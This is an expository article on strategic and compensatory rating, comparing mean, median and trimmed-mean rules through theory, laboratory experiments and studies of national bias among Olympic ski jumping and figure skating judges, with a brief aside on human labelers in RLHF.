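# Compensatory and strategic rating: how people shift their scores when they know how scores will be combined

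## Why averaging rewards a shifted score

In strategic rating, a rater chooses a score for its effect on a combined result, instead of the score they would give if they alone decided. Compensatory rating is a form of this in which the rater expects the other scores to be too high or too low, and shifts their own in the opposite direction to bring the result closer to the value they think is right. Raters can do this wherever several people score the same thing and a procedure, called the aggregation rule, combines their scores into one number. Examples include judges at a skating competition, reviewers of scientific papers and shoppers who leave stars on a website. The most familiar aggregation rule is the mean, which is the sum of the scores divided by the number of raters.

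On a panel of five that scores from 1 to 10, four raters average 8. The fifth thinks the performance deserves a 6 and wants the panel's result to be 6 too. If she reports 6, the mean is 7.6, but if she reports 1, it is 6.6. She can therefore bring the result much closer to 6 by reporting a score she does not believe.

Her honest score is the one she would give if she alone decided the result, and her target is the value she wants the result to have. Here both are 6. To find her best report, call the number of raters n, her target t and the mean of the other scores m. If she reports x, the overall mean is (x + (n − 1)m)/n. Setting that equal to t and solving gives

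x = t + (n − 1)(t − m)

The score she needs is the target plus, for every other rater, the gap between the target and the others' mean, because her single score has to offset all of theirs. In the example, that is 6 + 4 × (6 − 8) = −2. The scale stops at 1, so 1 is the best she can do.

LeGrand and Cytron, in *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity*, derive the same rule, with the same cut-off at the ends of the scale, and try it on five critics' ratings of the 1983 film *Videodrome*. On a scale from 0 to 1 the ratings were 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88, with a mean of 0.716. Supposing that all five critics meant what they wrote, the one who gave 0.88 would have done better with a 1, which lifts the mean to 0.74. (This is arithmetic about an incentive. Nobody is suggesting that the critic thought of it.)

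The best report can also fall between the ends of the scale. If the other four averaged 6.5 instead of 8, the formula would give 4, and the mean would be exactly 6. The fifth rater can hit her target whenever the others average between 5 and 7.25. Outside that range, the score she needs is off the scale. Counting 1s and 10s to detect compensatory rating will therefore miss the milder cases, where a rater who disagrees a little shifts her score by a few points.

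The argument so far assumes that the other raters' scores are fixed. When every rater reasons this way at once, theory predicts that most scores will move to the ends of the scale.

### Why the median is different

The median is the middle score when all the scores are in order. Suppose the four other raters gave 7, 7, 9 and 9, which still average 8. If the fifth rater gives an honest 6, the scores are 6, 7, 7, 9 and 9, and the median is 7. If she reports 1 instead, the median is still 7, because her score was already below the middle and lowering it further doesn't change which score is in the middle. She can move the median only by reporting a score above it. A report of 8 makes the median 8 and a report of 10 makes it 9, both of which are worse for her than 7.

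*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) gives the general argument for reviewers whose scores determine a paper's standing. If a reviewer's honest score is below the median, any other report at or below the median changes nothing, and a report above it either changes nothing or raises the median, moving it further from what the reviewer wants. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the honest score is above the median. If the honest score is the median, the reviewer already has the result they want. A rule like this is called strategyproof, because no report ever gives a reviewer a better result than the honest one.

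People objected to the mean long before the proof. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published a short paper in *Nature* called "One Vote, One Value". According to Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, Galton had in mind juries that set damages and committees that decide how much money to grant. The biography's chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes his objection that the average gives voting power to "cranks" "in proportion to their crankiness". He preferred the median because a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as too low or too high. His objection doesn't depend on strategy, since someone who sincerely wants an absurd sum moves the mean as far as someone who names it for effect.

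The median protects against shifted scores when the number of raters is odd. With an even number, the usual practice is to take the midpoint of the two middle scores, which can reward a shifted score again. Suppose three raters give 5, 8 and 9, and a fourth thinks the right score is 7. If the fourth reports 7, the midpoint is 7.5, but if the fourth reports 6, it is exactly 7. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* removes this incentive by always taking the lower of the two middle scores.

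Combining scores is harder when the questions are linked. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. Each expert's figures are consistent, but the medians are not. They are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of €2,900 billion, and the first two multiply to €2,756 billion. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions constrain one another in this way, any rule will sometimes reward a false report if it accepts any consistent judgements, treats all raters alike, is neutral between any two competing positions and always returns a consistent answer.

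The median also has a drawback, even in the simple case. LeGrand and Cytron give the example of five votes of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The median is 0, and it would still be 0 if the two people who voted 1 had not voted, whereas the mean of 0.4 reflects everyone. This sensitivity to every score is a good reason to like the mean, but strategic raters exploit it.

### Dropping the highest and lowest scores

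Many panels compromise by using a trimmed mean, dropping the highest and lowest scores and averaging the rest. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, treat this as a family of rules that differ in how many scores they drop. Dropping none gives the mean, dropping one from each end gives what they call the Olympic mean, which figure skating has used, and dropping all but the middle score gives the median.

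Trimming is meant to keep absurd scores from affecting the result by discarding them. This works when a rater's honest score is already the lowest. With the panel's other four scores at 7, 7, 9 and 9, the Olympic mean is 7.67 whether the fifth rater reports 6 or 1.

But suppose the others gave 5, 8, 9 and 9, and the fifth rater's honest score is 7. If she reports 7, the panel drops the 5 and one 9, and the mean of the remaining scores is 8. If she reports 1, the panel drops her 1 instead of the 5, along with one 9. The mean of 5, 8 and 9 is 7.33, which is nearer her target.

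So mild trimming still gives some raters a reason to exaggerate. Louis and colleagues' model yields the stronger prediction that raters will keep polarising under every degree of trimming short of the median.

### Four behaviours that leave similar traces

Suppose we have only a panel's five scores, four that average 8 and one 2. The fifth rater may have disliked the performance. If not, the rater may have shifted the score to compensate for the other four, or for another reason.

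A rater may be favouring a friend. A judge who would give a compatriot a 9 for a performance worth 7, even if he were the only judge, has too high a target and is not reacting to the other scores. By the definition above, 9 is his honest score, since "honest" describes a score that takes no account of the rest of the panel, but it can still be grossly unfair. A rater may also mark down a rival. This tends to happen when the raters are themselves in the competition, because a rater then gains if the rival does badly and so wants the result low whatever the rival deserves.

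Herding means moving one's score toward the scores others have given. Columbia Business School's *How Much Should We Trust Online Ratings?* (2013), which summarises a working paper by Omar Besbes and Marco Scarsini, compares it with compensation. Compensating reviewers exaggerate to pull the average toward the rating they think a product deserves, while herding reviewers move toward the average because they assume the crowd is right. In the researchers' model, compensation has limited influence on where the average finally settles and makes fake reviews less effective, whereas under herding a few early reviews can push a product's rating toward either extreme. Real ratings may mix the two, since *Do I Follow My Friends or the Crowd?* found that some film ratings moved toward earlier strangers' ratings and others moved away from them.

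The best way to tell these behaviours apart is to ask how the rater's score would have changed if the other scores had been different. On a panel of five, a rater who follows the formula exactly lowers her score by four points for every point the others' mean rises, until she reaches the end of the scale, while a herding rater raises his. A rater who is only favouring a friend or marking down a rival does neither, because his adjustment depends on whose performance it is. A single row of scores is not enough to distinguish these cases, which takes many panels, an experiment, or a change in the rules.

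A judge can also combine favouritism with compensation. One who wants a friend to get 9 and expects the rest of the panel to give 7 has good reason to report 10. A judge who suspects a colleague of inflating a compatriot's score may mark that athlete down to cancel it out, which looks to an observer the same as marking down a rival.

This matters when choosing a rule, because a strategyproof rule addresses only the compensating part. Under a median, the partial judge has no reason to score above 9, but he also has no reason to lower his score to 7. The median does limit how far one partial judge can move the result.

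### What compensation requires

For a rater to compensate deliberately, four things have to be in place.

1. The rater knows the aggregation rule. A shift that helps under a mean may do nothing under a median. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, accept that keeping voters in the dark about the rule, or about one another's votes, might weaken the incentive to manipulate. They doubt that anyone can count on it, and compare it to keeping a computer secure by hiding how it works.
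2. The rater sees the other scores or can guess them. Websites that display a running average make this easy: LeGrand and Cytron describe an eBay customer who punishes a merchant too harshly precisely because the merchant's rating is so high. Where scores are hidden a guess has to do, and a wrong guess is costly. If the fifth rater expects the others to average 8 and reports 1, but they in fact average 6, the mean falls to 5. An honest 6 would have hit her target.
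3. The rater cares about the result. Dietrich and List observe that people with a chance to manipulate may pass it up if they also care about being truthful. Other raters may have no particular result in mind. Besbes and Scarsini (2018), in *On Information Distortions in Online Ratings*, distinguish reviewers who want to help later customers from those who want to express themselves, much as they would by posting a picture. Someone who only wants to say how much they enjoyed a meal has no use for the formula.
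4. The rater has enough weight to move the result. Under a mean, shifting one's score by one point moves the result by 1/n. Put the fifth rater among 99 others who average 8, and the formula gives −192. The lowest score she can actually give brings the mean to 7.93, against 7.98 for an honest 6. The bigger the crowd, the further she would have to shift and the less she gets for it.

A judge on a small sports panel plausibly meets all four conditions. A shopper who adds the ten-thousandth rating to a popular product fails at least the last, though people do not always work out how little their score counts before giving it.

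### Labelers and reward models

The same question arises for AI models, because developers train many of them on human judgements, usually through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People called labelers compare or score a model's outputs. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements so that it can score any output, and then train the first model to produce outputs that score highly. A reward model fitted to many people's judgements combines them, even if nobody deliberately chose an aggregation rule. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a labeler who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and suspects that two others will give it 6. The labeler can lower the mean from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but a median would stay at 6. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest that labelers might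 misreport to make a model favour their own views. Both papers describe what a labeler could gain, but neither presents evidence that real labelers have misreported for this purpose.

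## Votes by mean and by median in the laboratory

When everyone on a panel knows the formula for the best report, each new report changes the best report for all the others. Suppose five raters score on a scale from 0 to 10, with targets of 2, 7, 7.5, 8 and 9. If they all report honestly, the mean is 6.7. They then revise in turn, each choosing the best report given the others' latest scores.

| Rater who revises | Reports afterwards | Mean |
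|---|---|---|
| nobody yet | 2, 7, 7.5, 8, 9 | 6.7 |
| target 9 | 2, 7, 7.5, 8, 10 | 6.9 |
| target 8 | 2, 7, 7.5, 10, 10 | 7.3 |
| target 7.5 | 2, 7, 8.5, 10, 10 | 7.5 |
| target 7 | 2, 4.5, 8.5, 10, 10 | 7.0 |
| target 2 | 0, 4.5, 8.5, 10, 10 | 6.6 |
| target 7.5 | 0, 4.5, 10, 10, 10 | 6.9 |
| target 7 | 0, 5, 10, 10, 10 | 7.0 |

The raters stop revising at this point. The three who want more than 7 are already at 10, and the one who wants 2 is already at 0. The rater who wants 7 already has that result, so any other report would make it worse for her. This set of reports is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by changing their own report while the others keep theirs.

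The final scores look sharply divided, although four of the five targets lie within two points of each other and the result has hardly changed. Even the 5, which looks moderate, is two points below its rater's target.

Revising in a different order would not have changed the resting point. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that the mean has exactly one equilibrium result for any set of targets. Suppose there were two, a high one and a low one. Anyone who reports more than 0 at the high result must have a target at least that high, which is above the low result, so they report 10 at the low result. Everyone else reports 0 at the high result, so they cannot report less at the low one. Every report is therefore at least as large at the low result as at the high one, so the low result cannot be lower.

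Renault and Trannoy also found a way to calculate the result from the targets. If some of the five raters report 10 and the rest report 0, the mean can be 2, 4, 6 or 8. In order, these four fixed points and the five targets are 2, 2, 4, 6, 7, 7.5, 8, 8 and 9. Their median, 7, is the equilibrium result. This is because three raters want more than 7, and their 10s alone bring the mean to 6. A fourth 10 would bring it to 8, so the rater who wants 7 can get exactly that.

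The fixed points depend on the endpoints of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 20 they would be 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the same five targets would give a result of 8. Lengthening the scale at one end can therefore change the result even if nobody's opinion changes.

### Moulin's theorem

Medians with added fixed points go back to a 1980 study by the economist Hervé Moulin. He assumed that voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter has one best value and likes results less the further they lie from it on either side. Moulin proved that for such voters the median is strategyproof even if the rule adds fixed points to the reports, one fewer than there are voters.

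The proof holds every report constant except one rater's. The other reports and the fixed points then determine a lower and an upper limit on the result. If the rater's report falls between the limits, it becomes the result. Otherwise, the result is the nearer limit. So a rater who honestly reports their target gets it if it lies between the limits, and otherwise gets the nearer limit, which is as close to the target as any report could bring the result.

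In the example, the rater wants a result of 2, and the other four raters honestly report 7, 7.5, 8 and 9. Under an ordinary median, her report can only move the result between the limits of 7.5 and 8. If she honestly reports 2, the result is 7.5, the closest to 2 she can get.

Moulin's theorem also includes the converse. As *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) restates it, these medians are the only strategyproof rules that treat all voters alike and are efficient, meaning that they never choose a result when another would suit some voters better and none worse. With half the fixed points at each end of the scale, the rule is the ordinary median. Other splits between the ends give the lowest score, the second lowest and so on, and *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) points out that each of these rules is strategyproof too. For example, members of a panel that always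 published its second-lowest score would have no reason to shift their scores, even though the results would be harsh.

All of this depends on single-peaked preferences. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about rules that choose one result from voters' rankings when voters may rank the results in any order. If at least three results are possible and the rule can produce every one of them, then either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

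The theorem does not apply to single-peaked preferences because single-peakedness rules out many of those orders. For example, someone whose best score is 0 cannot prefer 10 to 5. When people do hold such preferences, they can sometimes gain by misreporting them, even under the median. For instance, three councillors might use the median to decide what share of a planned bridge to build. Two of them report 40% and 100%. The third would like no bridge at all, but thinks part of a bridge is worse than a whole one. If she honestly reports 0%, the median is 40%. If she reports 100%, the town builds the whole bridge, which she prefers. Single-peakedness is easier to accept for scores, since someone who thinks a performance deserves a 6 will presumably mind a 7 less than a 9.

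### Doing the shifting for the raters

LeGrand and Cytron build their rating systems on the idea that if theory can predict where strategic raters will push the mean, a website could make the strategic adjustments for them. The idea comes from declared-strategy voting, which Lorrie Cranor and Cytron described in 1996. Voters state their preferences, and a program votes as effectively as possible for each of them in simulated elections.

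The program needs only one pass for ratings. It sorts the raters from highest rating to lowest and gives each the best report, assuming that everyone further down the list reports the minimum. In the example, it assigns 10 to each of the raters who want 9, 8 and 7.5, then 5 to the one who wants 7 and 0 to the one who wants 2. The site publishes the mean of these simulated reports, which is 7. For *Videodrome*, the simulated reports are 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. The published rating would be 0.7, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.716 and a median of 0.8. The critic who gave 0.88 can no longer gain by writing 1, because the program already reports 1 for him.

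LeGrand and Cytron prove that no rater gains from a false rating under this system. It is one of Moulin's medians, with the fixed points evenly spaced along the scale. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) cites a result by Freeman and colleagues about dividing a budget between two uses. They show that this system is the only proportional rule among strategyproof rules that treat voters alike and whose outcome never jumps when a report changes slightly. Proportional means that if three voters want all the money for one use and two want all of it for the other, the money splits 60 to 40.

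The simulated reports need not stay on the raters' own scale. If the program may use anything from −99 to 100, it submits −99, −99, 2, 100 and 100 for the *Videodrome* critics. The mean of these reports is 0.8, which is the median of the critics' own ratings. Widening the range moves the fixed points past the ends of the scale until the result depends only on the ratings. LeGrand and Cytron used 4,581 films from the review site Metacritic to look for the range whose results stay closest to the ordinary mean. The best range ran from about −0.84 to 1.90, and its results typically differed from the mean by about 3 points on a scale of 100. So a site could use a strategyproof rating that looks much like the average its readers are used to. The fit assumes that the critics rated honestly, which LeGrand and Cytron could only hope was true.

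### Exaggeration and counter-exaggeration

Raters often have to choose their scores before they see the others. *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) models this case. In one example, a company board is considering a project. Each director investigates one aspect of it, such as cost or risk, and privately learns how well the project scores on that aspect. The board then mechanically averages the reported scores. All the directors agree that the decision should follow the true average, but each also leans for or against the project by an amount that everybody knows.

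Call the number of directors n and one director's bias b, so that she wants the result to be the true average plus b. Away from the ends of the scale, her best report is her true score plus a shift:

shift = n × b + the total by which she expects the others to under-report

The term n × b is plain exaggeration. She would add it even if everyone else were honest, because her report makes up only 1/n of the average. She adds the rest, which Rausser and colleagues call counter-exaggeration, only because she expects the others to shift too.

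Suppose two directors have biases of +1 and −1. If the opponent of the project is honest, its supporter adds 2. The opponent then subtracts 2 for his own bias and 2 more to cancel hers. She then adds 6, he subtracts 8, and no pair of shifts satisfies both. Rausser and colleagues prove that only a limit on the reports can end this escalation. In equilibrium, every director except at most one sometimes reports an end of the scale.

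In their model, a narrower scale doesn't help, even though it rules out the most extreme reports. When two opposed factions mirror each other and the scale already covers every possible true score, moving both ends outward by a point makes the biased directors exaggerate by exactly one point more. The other directors can allow for this predictable shift, so no information is lost and everyone is as well off as before. Making the scale narrower than the range of true scores does harm, because directors who saw quite different things then report the same number at the end of the scale, and the other directors can't allow for that.

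This prediction is about people who know one another's biases and calculate well. Committee members may come close to that, but strangers on a review site will not. Rausser and colleagues think that many reviewers, perhaps most, don't rate strategically even when they could.

### A test of trimming

Laboratory experiments can show how closely people follow the theory, because the experimenter assigns each subject a target number and pays them more the closer the combined result is to it. Subjects have no reason to favour a friend or to think the group knows better, so any gap between a subject's vote and target is either strategy or error.

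Louis and colleagues ran such an experiment with 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each round, groups of five voted on a number from 1 to 100, and each student earned 100 points minus the distance between the group's number and their own target. The votes were combined by the mean for a third of the students, by the median for another third, and by the Olympic mean, which drops the highest and lowest votes, for the rest. They played up to 80 rounds in changing groups. Conditions were close to ideal for compensation, since the students knew everyone's target, watched the votes come in and had at least 20 seconds to revise their own.

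Under a trimmed mean, any number can be a Nash equilibrium, because if all five raters report it, the rule discards any single departure and nobody can gain by changing alone. Louis and colleagues therefore look for sets of reports that no group of raters could gain by changing together. As before, the result is unique and equals the median of the targets and some fixed points. For five raters on a scale from 0 to 10, the fixed points are 2, 4, 6 and 8 under the mean; 0, 3.33, 6.67 and 10 under the Olympic mean; and 0, 0, 10 and 10 under the median.

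In the example that opened this section, the Olympic mean gives 7, as the mean does, but the rater who wants 7 now has to report 1 instead of 5 to get it, so trimming makes her score less honest. If the five raters instead want 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 6.5 and 8.5, strategic voting gives 4 under the mean, 3.33 under the Olympic mean and 2.5 under the median. Louis and colleagues prove that, in general, when raters are strategic, more trimming never moves the result nearer the centre of the scale or away from the middle target.

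The students' votes bore out most of this. Each figure below is an average distance on the scale from 1 to 100.

| | Mean | Olympic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to own target, all subjects | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| Vote to own target, subject with the middle target | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Vote to own target, subjects next to the middle | 22.5 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| Vote to own target, two outermost subjects | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |
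| Result to the middle target | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| Result to the centre of the scale | 15.6 | 20.3 | 31.1 |

Votes strayed about as far from targets under the Olympic mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores, as under the mean, and the small difference could be due to chance. Most votes under both rules were at an end of the scale. Subjects with the most extreme targets moderated their votes a little under the Olympic mean, perhaps because they gained nothing by exaggerating a vote that would be dropped anyway. Results under both rules were much closer to the equilibrium than to the honest outcome. When Louis and colleagues fitted the results as a blend of the equilibrium and the honest outcome, the equilibrium received 77% of the weight.

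The differences between the rules would probably be smaller on an ordinary panel. Louis and colleagues picked the targets so that the rules would disagree. When the middle target is near the centre of the scale, all three rules give much the same result. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, also object that people with assigned targets resemble factions dividing a budget more than experts judging a performance. They found less favouritism under trimming in their own data from freestyle skiing.

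The two outermost subjects strayed about as far from their targets under the median as under the mean. This is consistent with Moulin's theorem, because a rater far from the middle does as well with almost any report on the same side as with an honest one. The median can therefore protect a result from strategic rating even when individual scores are unreliable as measures of opinion.

### Several quantities at once

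Many panels decide more than one number. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, give an example with three voters and three projects. One voter wants to split the budget equally between the first and second projects, another between the first and third, and the last between the second and third. The median for every project is half the budget, so the medians add up to one and a half times the budget. The means always add up to exactly the budget if each voter's proposal does.

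An obvious repair is to scale the medians up or down until they fit, which Puppe and Rollmann call the normalised median. But the scaling gives voters something to exploit. Five voters propose these divisions of 100 units:

| Voter | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| D | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| E | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 60 |

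The medians add up to 80, and scaling them up to total 100 gives 12.5, 12.5 and 75. Voter A wanted only 60 for project 3. If she proposes 35, 35 and 30 instead, the medians become 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to 20, 20 and 60, as she wanted.

A better repair won't fully solve the problem. LeGrand and Cytron cite a 1991 theorem by Lin Zhou showing that, when voters may hold any single-peaked preferences over two or more quantities, no method is generally strategyproof except letting one voter decide. Taking the median of each quantity separately is strategyproof when any combination of values is possible and no voter's best value for one quantity depends on another. A fixed budget violates the first condition. Applying the median to reward models raises the same difficulty, because they have many parameters to set at once.

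According to Rollmann, in *Voting over Resource Allocation*, voting by mean has a single, efficient equilibrium in one-dimensional problems, but this result doesn't carry over to several dimensions.

Puppe and Rollmann tested both rules on 120 subjects, mainly students, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Groups of five divided 100 units among three projects, half the groups by the mean and half by the normalised median. For each set of targets, subjects voted five times knowing only their own target and three times knowing everyone's. This produced 2,880 votes.

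Only 6.18% of votes under the mean were honest, compared with 18.96% under the normalised median. A vote counted as honest only if it matched the subject's target on all three projects. This is a strict test, but votes were also further from the targets under the mean. Subjects seem to have learned to shift their votes. In the rounds where they knew only their own target, honest votes under the mean fell from 21.05% in the first round to 2.34% in the fifth (excluding one role in which the honest vote was the equilibrium vote). None of the subjects who could have exploited the normalised median in the way voter A does worked out how to do it.

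Even so, four in five votes under the normalised median were dishonest, though many of these were harmless. Nearly 60% of all votes under that rule, honest or not, would have been the subject's best choice if everyone else had voted honestly. Subjects whose targets put them in the decisive position voted honestly more often than the rest (29.86% against 16.23%), and the gap was wider when they could see everyone's targets. In a questionnaire, some subjects said they had misreported to irritate the others, a motive that is missing from the theories of both the mean and the median.

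Average payoffs were about 18% higher under the normalised median than under the mean. Puppe and Rollmann had chosen the targets so that the most natural equilibrium gave the same division under both rules, so the difference must come from how people departed from equilibrium. The median probably did better because most mistaken votes have little or no effect on it, while every one moves the mean. Puppe and Rollmann warn against generalising from four sets of targets and one payoff formula. Under that formula, payoffs fell steeply when the result was even slightly off a subject's target, which favours a rule that often matches somebody's target exactly.

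### What the median gives up

The median depends on which side of the result each rater is on, not on how far away they are or how much they care. Three raters with a slight preference for a low score can outvote two who care a great deal. With the mean, a more distant score changes the result more, but distance is only a rough measure of how much a rater cares, and strategic voting removes much of the information it carries. In the opening example, the raters who wanted 7.5 and 9 both reported 10.

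The mean still reflects how many voters are on each side, and Renault and Trannoy think this is valuable in a society with a permanent minority. They imagine a community dividing school funds between Arabic and Hebrew schools, where everyone cares about only one kind. If the voters split 60 to 40, the smaller group gets nothing under the median but 40% of the money under the mean, without anyone having to misreport. Some tax systems already work like this. Households in Ontario and Saskatchewan, for example, may choose whether their property tax supports the public or the separate school board.

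Strategic rating can also give a minority too much influence over a mean. Suppose three raters want 3 and two want 4, again on a scale from 0 to 10. The honest mean is 3.4. If the two report 10 and the three report 0, the mean is 4, which is what the minority wanted. Renault and Trannoy suggest capping votes in such cases, and here a ceiling of 8 would lower the mean to 3.2.

Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023) found in *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the payoff of whoever does worst. For the raters who want 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 6.5 and 8.5, strategic voting under the mean produces a score that is 2.9 points from their targets on average and 4.5 points from the target of the worst-off rater. Under the median, the average distance falls to 2.6 points, but the rater who wants 8.5 ends up 6 points away.

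## Ski jumping and figure skating judges

Nobody assigns sports judges a target, so an unusually low score may be an honest opinion rather than an attempt to shift the result. Researchers can use nationality to help distinguish the two. Judges tend to favour athletes from their own country, their colleagues know it, and panels change from one competition to the next. If judges compensate for one another's favouritism, foreign judges should score an athlete lower when one of the athlete's compatriots is on the panel than when none is.

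Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, looked for compensatory and strategic scoring after the 2002 Salt Lake City Winter Olympics, where a French figure skating judge allegedly traded votes with a Russian colleague. In both ski jumping and figure skating, judges gave their compatriots higher scores than the other judges did. The rest of the panel appeared to offset this bias in ski jumping but add to it in figure skating.

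### Measuring national bias

An athlete with a compatriot on the panel may score well because the athlete is good, so researchers compare the scores that different judges give the same performance. Suppose a ski jumping judge scores her compatriots on average 0.3 points higher than her colleagues do for the same jumps. If she also scores foreigners 0.1 points higher than her colleagues do, then 0.1 points of the difference are general leniency and the other 0.2 are national bias.

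A regression makes this comparison for all judges and performances at once. Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, set out the equation that studies of sports judging use in one variant or another:

score = β × C + performance effect + judge effect + error

C is 1 if the judge and the athlete come from the same country and 0 otherwise. The performance effect captures what all the judges saw, the judge effect captures leniency, and β measures the national bias.

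*National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviews 68 works on the subject. Among the estimates that can be put in the same units, including Zitzewitz's, the bias is between 13% and 50% of the within-performance standard deviation, the typical spread among judges who score the same performance. The bias is therefore smaller than ordinary disagreement among judges, but it is always in the same direction.

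However, this equation can't detect compensation. Suppose some jumps deserve an 18, and the compatriot judge gives them 18.5 on average while the other four give 18. The gap is 0.5, the same as if the compatriot gave 18.4 and the others gave 17.9. The estimate of β is the compatriot's favour plus the other judges' deduction. Compensation therefore makes a sport's judges look more nationalistic than they are, and vote trading makes them look less so.

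### How the rest of the panel responds

To separate the two, researchers compare the scores an athlete gets from foreign judges with and without a compatriot on the panel. The equation becomes:

score = β × C + δ × P + η × H + athlete effect + judge effect + event effect + error

P is 1 if another judge on the panel comes from the athlete's country, and H is 1 if the athlete is competing at home. The athlete effect stands for the athlete's usual standard and the event effect for the general level of scoring that day. The key number is δ, which is negative if the other judges compensate and positive if they join in the favouritism.

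In ski jumping, five judges score the style of each jump. Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, writes that a judge from the jumper's own country gives a higher score, but that the other four lower theirs "ever so slightly", which leaves the jumper no better or worse off. Under a plain mean, those four can cancel a favour of 0.4 points by each taking off only 0.1.

Ski jumping drops the highest and lowest style scores. If the compatriot's inflated score is dropped, the other judges' deductions still lower the jumper's total, with no inflation left to offset. This may be why Braeunig, unlike Zitzewitz, suggests that jumpers can be hurt by having a compatriot on the panel.

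Zitzewitz attributes the deductions to a preference for fairness. In his data, they were larger when the compatriot judge came from a country with a history of strong bias, as one would expect if the other judges were trying to cancel that bias. Rivalry explains this pattern less well, because a judge who wanted to hold back a rival would want to do so whoever else was on the panel.

In figure skating, the other judges gave higher scores to skaters with a compatriot on the panel. Zitzewitz reads this as vote trading, in which judges support each other's skaters, and he thinks it accounts for most of the benefit of having a compatriot judge. Skaters also gained when their compatriots were judging a different event at the competition. Herding, in which judges follow the compatriot's score, can't easily explain that gain because the skater's own panel had no compatriot.

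He also looked for blocs by estimating which grouping of countries made the observed marks most probable. The groups closely matched the sides in the 2002 scandal, but according to Braeunig, the study found no considerable bias within the blocs. Analyses of the scores have also found no direct evidence against the French judge, who admitted to collusion and then withdrew the admission.

Braeunig doubts that vote trading adds much. He cites later work by Zitzewitz in which the total effect of having a compatriot judge was 17.8% of the within-performance standard deviation under figure skating's old scoring system and 13.7% under its replacement. Both figures are near the low end of the estimates for a single judge's bias, but they may not be comparable with those estimates. Marks under the new system were anonymous, so the effect presumably refers to the whole panel's marks. If so, most of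 the 13.7% must have come from the other judges, because one judge on a panel of nine who inflates a score by half a standard deviation raises the mean by less than 6% of a standard deviation.

### Who appoints the judges

Zitzewitz explains the contrast partly through judges' careers. In ski jumping, the international federation chose the Olympic judges and tended to pick the less biased ones. In figure skating, national federations made the choice, and biased judges were more likely to be selected.

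Judges' behaviour at lesser competitions fits this account. Ski jumping judges were less biased there than at major events, apparently because they didn't want to hurt their chances of being chosen to judge at the Olympics. Figure skating judges were more biased at lesser competitions than at major ones, and Zitzewitz suspects that pressure from their federations made some of them more biased than they wanted to be.

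The comparison covers only two sports, and they differ in other ways. Instruments measure how far a ski jumper flies, so style scores decide only part of the result. Figure skating competitions include several events, which gives judges more votes to trade. The appointment rules could well explain why one sport has more biased judges than the other. They less clearly explain why unbiased judges would bother to correct a colleague, and Zitzewitz himself partly credits the culture of a sport.

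The International Skating Union (ISU) responded to the 2002 scandal by hiding which judge gave which mark. Its argument was that a judge who had promised a vote could then secretly break the promise. But anonymity also kept outsiders from checking the judges, and Zitzewitz found that biases grew by about 20%. (This is hard to square with the fall from 17.8% to 13.7%, unless the judges' marks also became more spread out.)

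The ISU ended judges' anonymity in 2016. Liu and Shen have since collected ten seasons of marks from 172 competitions and express the bias as a percentage of roughly the best score of the season. It averaged 2.43% in the first two seasons, 1.92% in the next period and 1.44% from 2021/22 on. The drops coincided with suspensions of biased judges and closer reviews of all judges' marks, but the first drop also coincided with new scoring rules. For major championships, the ISU now draws lots to choose which federations supply judges, though each chosen federation still nominates its own judge.

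### Discarding too many scores

Zitzewitz also argues that both sports, especially figure skating, discard extreme scores too aggressively. One drawback is that discarding scores loses information. If five judges are honest and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, dropping the highest and lowest scores makes the variance of the result about 13% larger than averaging all five would. Using only the median makes it about 43% larger. These increases are equivalent to cutting the panel from five judges to about 4.4 and 3.5, respectively.

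He adds that extreme truncation may make vote trading easier. On a panel of nine that uses the median, five judges who agree to favour a skater decide the result, and none of them has to give a conspicuous score. An honest judge who wants to compensate cannot, because the result stands however low the other four scores are.

Figure skating now drops only the highest and lowest of the nine marks for each jump, spin or other element. Liu and Shen calculate that this removes a small part of a typical judge's bias. A judge who adds one grade to an element often stays within the range of her colleagues' grades, so her mark counts. If her mark is dropped, one that would otherwise have been dropped counts instead.

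They also redrew the judging panels for the 2026 Winter Olympics many times under the ISU's own rules and rescored the events. The ice dance title changed hands in 45% to 57% of the redraws and the women's title in 20% to 27%, depending on how they modelled honest disagreement. They would rather keep the leading skaters' federations off the panel than rely on trimming. (The introduction of trimming in halfpipe skiing allows a more direct test of what it does.)

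### A second look at figure skating

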